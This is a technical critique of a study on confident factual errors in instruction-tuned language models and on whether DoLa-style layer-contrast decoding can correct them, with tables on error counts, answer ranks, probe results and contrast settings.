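| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Share of tuned model's errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 4.9 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 16.5 |

Confident errors made up less than 1 per cent of each base model's errors, so the limit at 0.909 would have mattered less in base models, on which Chuang and colleagues developed DoLa. Even in the tuned models, most errors are not in the confident group, though some of the other errors may also contain a decisive token above 0.909.

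The errors seem to be real. Two annotators checked 500 of them without knowing which model had written each answer, and confirmed that 493 were false.

The researchers' figures for accuracy are less reliable. In their main table, tuning lowers Mistral 7B's accuracy from 52.3 to 41.6 per cent. In a table that separates the two sets of questions, tuning raises it from 28.5 to 38.2 per cent on PopQA and from 45.1 to 59.6 per cent on TriviaQA. These two sets make up the whole test, so the base model can't score 52.3 per cent overall when it scores lower on both. The tables also give different numbers of confident errors for the tuned Qwen3 8B, 1,768 in one and 924 in the other. But both tables show confident errors rising about tenfold or more after tuning for the four models they share. We can therefore trust the direction and rough scale of the increase, but we can't tell whether tuning made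 the models more or less accurate.

To see whether the chat format was responsible, the researchers gave three tuned models plain prompts instead. Confident errors fell but remained 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. They also followed Tülu 3, an openly documented series of models built on Llama 3.1 8B, through its training. The base model made 63 confident errors. The count rose to 258 after training on example answers, to 621 after training on people's and models' preferences between answers, and to 852 after reinforcement learning with answers a program can check. Simhi and colleagues' comparison of the two Mistral versions independently supports the finding that tuning raises the confidence of wrong answers.

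The researchers argue that preference training keeps widening the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, even when the model has no relevant knowledge, so they tried capping that gap. After eight passes through the training data, Mistral 7B made 1,559 confident errors with the cap and 2,409 without it, a reduction of 35.3 per cent. But the model had made 1,615 before this extra training, so the cap mostly prevented an increase. After a single pass, the cap reduced confident errors by only 2.4 per cent.

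### Late agreement on right and wrong answers

The researchers then used the logit lens to find the layer at which the first token of the model's answer settled, meaning that it ranked first from that layer on. They took 500 confident errors and 500 confident right answers from each of two tuned models. In Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, right answers settled at layer 27.3 on average and errors at layer 28.4. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, both settled at layer 35.3 on average. In the base versions, answers also settled in roughly the last 15 per cent of layers, with errors less than one layer behind right answers.

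In Mistral, the top token's logit was at most 0.3 above the second-ranked token's up to layer 26, then moved more than 4 points ahead within three layers. A 4-point lead makes the top token about 55 times as probable as the second. This late jump occurred for both right and wrong answers, so it could not be used to tell them apart.

The researchers acknowledge that some of this similarity comes from selection, because every answer in both groups had to end with a large lead. The result doesn't show that right and wrong answers rise alike when the model is less certain, which is when DoLa can change the answer.

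The result still fits poorly with the idea that Seattle leads early and Olympia catches up. Of the 500 checked errors, 31.8 per cent substituted a more famous or typical example for the right one, and 44.2 per cent named something closely related to it. Such answers should look plausible at every depth, yet their lead appeared only near the final layer. A tuned lens might show the wrong answers earlier, as it did for the errors that Jiang and colleagues studied, but DoLa uses the logit lens.

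One real case closely resembles the Olympia example. Asked for the capital of Saskatchewan, tuned Qwen3 8B answered Saskatoon, the province's largest city, with a confidence of 0.987. The correct answer, Regina, ranked second at layer 16 but had fallen to 14th just before the final layer. If Saskatoon had no great lead at layer 16, its odds relative to Regina rose steeply afterwards, and contrasting the final layer with layer 16 would have favoured the wrong city even more. In all eight cases the researchers print, the right answer ranked higher at layer 16 than near the end. Because the researchers chose these cases, the examples don't show how common the pattern is.

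### How far behind the right answer was

For each confident error, the researchers also recorded the rank of the right answer's first token in the vocabulary. When an answer could begin with several tokens, they used the highest-ranked one. The table gives percentages of confident errors, except in the last column.

| Model and questions | Right token first | In the top 5 | In the top 100 | Median rank |
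|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 7.2 | 46.1 | 91.7 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B, PopQA | 1.9 | 20.9 | 65.3 | 42 |
| Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | 11.6 | 55.8 | 93.7 | 5 |
| Qwen3 8B, PopQA | 1.6 | 28.1 | 81.0 | 16 |

A right token can rank first in a wrong answer when the two answers begin alike, as two people named John would.

The researchers take the higher ranks on TriviaQA as evidence that the models retained common facts, and the lower ranks on PopQA as evidence of gaps. That is plausible, but a well-known country could rank fifth when a question asks for a country, even if the model knew nothing about the event. Simhi and colleagues' test gives better evidence that the model knew the fact.

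Even a token ranked fifth is of little use to DoLa when the top token is very probable. If the top token has a probability of 0.95, the tokens ranked second to fifth share at most 0.05, so the fifth has at most 0.0125. Both it and the second-ranked token fall below DoLa's threshold, which is 0.095 in this case.

The differences in logits confirm this. The top token's logit averaged 9.79 points above the right token's in Mistral and 10.42 in Qwen, while the threshold allows a difference of at most $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. A difference of 9.79 makes the top token about 18,000 times as probable as the right one. Even when the right token ranked between second and fifth, the difference was between 3 and 10 points in 69 per cent of cases.

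These figures put a rough upper limit on the share of confident errors that DoLa could correct at the first token. The right token ranked between second and fifth in about 26 per cent of Mistral's confident errors and 33 per cent of Qwen's. If at most 31 per cent of those cases were within the threshold, the right token was eligible in no more than about 8 to 10 per cent of confident errors. A token ranked sixth or lower could pass only if the top token had a probability of two-thirds or less, which must be rare in answers that average 0.95. To be chosen, an eligible right token would also need to have grown by the largest factor.

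### What the probe could detect

The researchers trained linear probes to separate 2,000 confident right answers from 2,000 confident errors, using the states of versions of Mistral 7B at layers 8, 16, 24 and 31. At layers 16 and 24, the probes scored between 0.75 and 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing.

In the main text, the researchers say the probes support the conclusion that the right answer is not hidden in the states. In the appendix, they conclude that the states still distinguish truth from falsehood. But the probes were trained only to predict whether the model's answer was correct, which doesn't require any information about the right answer. A probe could do fairly well by recognising obscure subjects. The result is therefore not evidence for or against hidden knowledge of the right answer.

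The mix of questions could also have helped the probes. PopQA supplied 72 per cent of tuned Mistral's confident errors but only 50 per cent of its confident right answers. If the probe's examples had the same proportions, a probe that only recognised which dataset a question came from would score about 0.61. One row of the results is also labelled "Mistral-7B Base", which is puzzling because that model made fewer than 100 confident errors in the main comparison and the probe needed 2,000.

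Some of these errors persist even when the model has the correct evidence in its prompt, which contrast does not supply. In another test, the researchers gave Mistral a Wikipedia passage or a short statement of the fact, and by their count about 32 per cent of the confident errors remained.

### The tests of contrast

On the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, the researchers' version of layer contrast reduced confident errors from 324 to 297 (8.3 per cent) while keeping 97.1 per cent of the confident right answers. This was the largest reduction among the five methods they compared. They counted an error as removed if the model gave the right answer, declined to answer or hedged, so some removed errors may not have been corrected.

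A larger comparison in the appendix gives less encouraging results. It covers four other models and includes a second run of normal greedy decoding as a control. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Errors removed, greedy control | Errors removed, contrast | Right answers kept, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 3.7 | 6.2 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.5 | 5.7 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 3.4 | 99.0 |
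| Tülu 3 8B, after preference training | 0.5 | 2.2 | 98.3 |

The control should have removed no errors, since it used the same decoding method that had produced them. The control's gains probably come from differences in how the researchers ran or scored the two tests. After subtracting those gains, contrast gains 0.2 to 2.5 points on the three models that kept at least 97 per cent of their right answers. On Qwen, contrast removed more errors but also lost 117 right answers, for a net loss of 83. None of the four models matched the 8.3 per cent in the main text, and the researchers report no control for that result.

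They also tried 24 contrast settings on 200 confident errors and 200 confident right answers, varying the early layer, the strength of the contrast and the scaling of the early layer's scores. Among settings that kept at least 97 per cent of the right answers, the best had a net gain of 2 to 4 answers. These were the best of many attempts, so even these small gains may be luck. One setting that contrasted Mistral's final layer with layer 20 corrected 22 errors but lost 16 right answers.

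One Qwen setting kept only 2 of the 200 right answers. It subtracted a fifth of the unscaled scores taken from the layer just below the top. On the questions Qwen had got wrong, the right answer's median rank fell from 7th to 4,533rd. When that layer's scores were scaled differently, at the same contrast strength, Qwen kept all 200 right answers and corrected 4 errors. The collapse may therefore have come from unscaled scores that were too large, and it is weak evidence about layer contrast in general.

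### How much this applies to DoLa

The researchers call their method DoLa, but it differs from the method that Chuang and colleagues proposed. They describe it as

$$\tilde z = z_N - \alpha\, z_M$$

where $z_N$ and $z_M$ are the logits from the final and earlier layers. Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the contrast, not the threshold. They set it to 0.2 in the comparison of published methods, whereas DoLa in effect uses 1. They also used fixed layers close to the top instead of choosing one for each token. And they describe no plausibility threshold.

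The threshold missing from the researchers' version matters most. With it, the first token of most confident answers would have no competitors, so DoLa would leave that token unchanged. The first tokens of the tuned models' confident errors had an average probability of 0.948 in Mistral and 0.961 in Qwen, and those of their right answers 0.971 and 0.984. All four averages exceed 0.909, the probability above which no other token can pass the threshold. DoLa would therefore probably have kept nearly all the right answers, including those that the worst Qwen setting lost, and corrected even fewer errors than the researchers' version did.

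DoLa could still have corrected some confident errors, because the researchers' cut-off applies to the average over an answer's tokens. In an answer of $n$ tokens, one token can have a probability as low as $0.95^n$ if the model is certain of all the others. That is about 0.90 for two tokens and 0.81 for four, which leaves enough probability for one or two rivals to pass DoLa's threshold. When the answer is a single token, the threshold excludes every rival, so DoLa can't correct a confident error.

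Removing the threshold would not necessarily help. The researchers offer a proof that contrast leaves a confident error in place when the early layer is nearly flat across the candidate answers. Their proof assumes that the model never learned the right answer, and supporters of the retrieval view would not expect contrast to work in that case either. But the arithmetic requires only a flat early layer, so it also applies to facts the model holds. For contrast to reverse a lead of 9.79 logits at DoLa's full strength, the early layer would have to favour the wrong answer over the right one by more than 9.79 logits. At a strength of 0.2, it would have to favour the wrong answer by about 49 logits.
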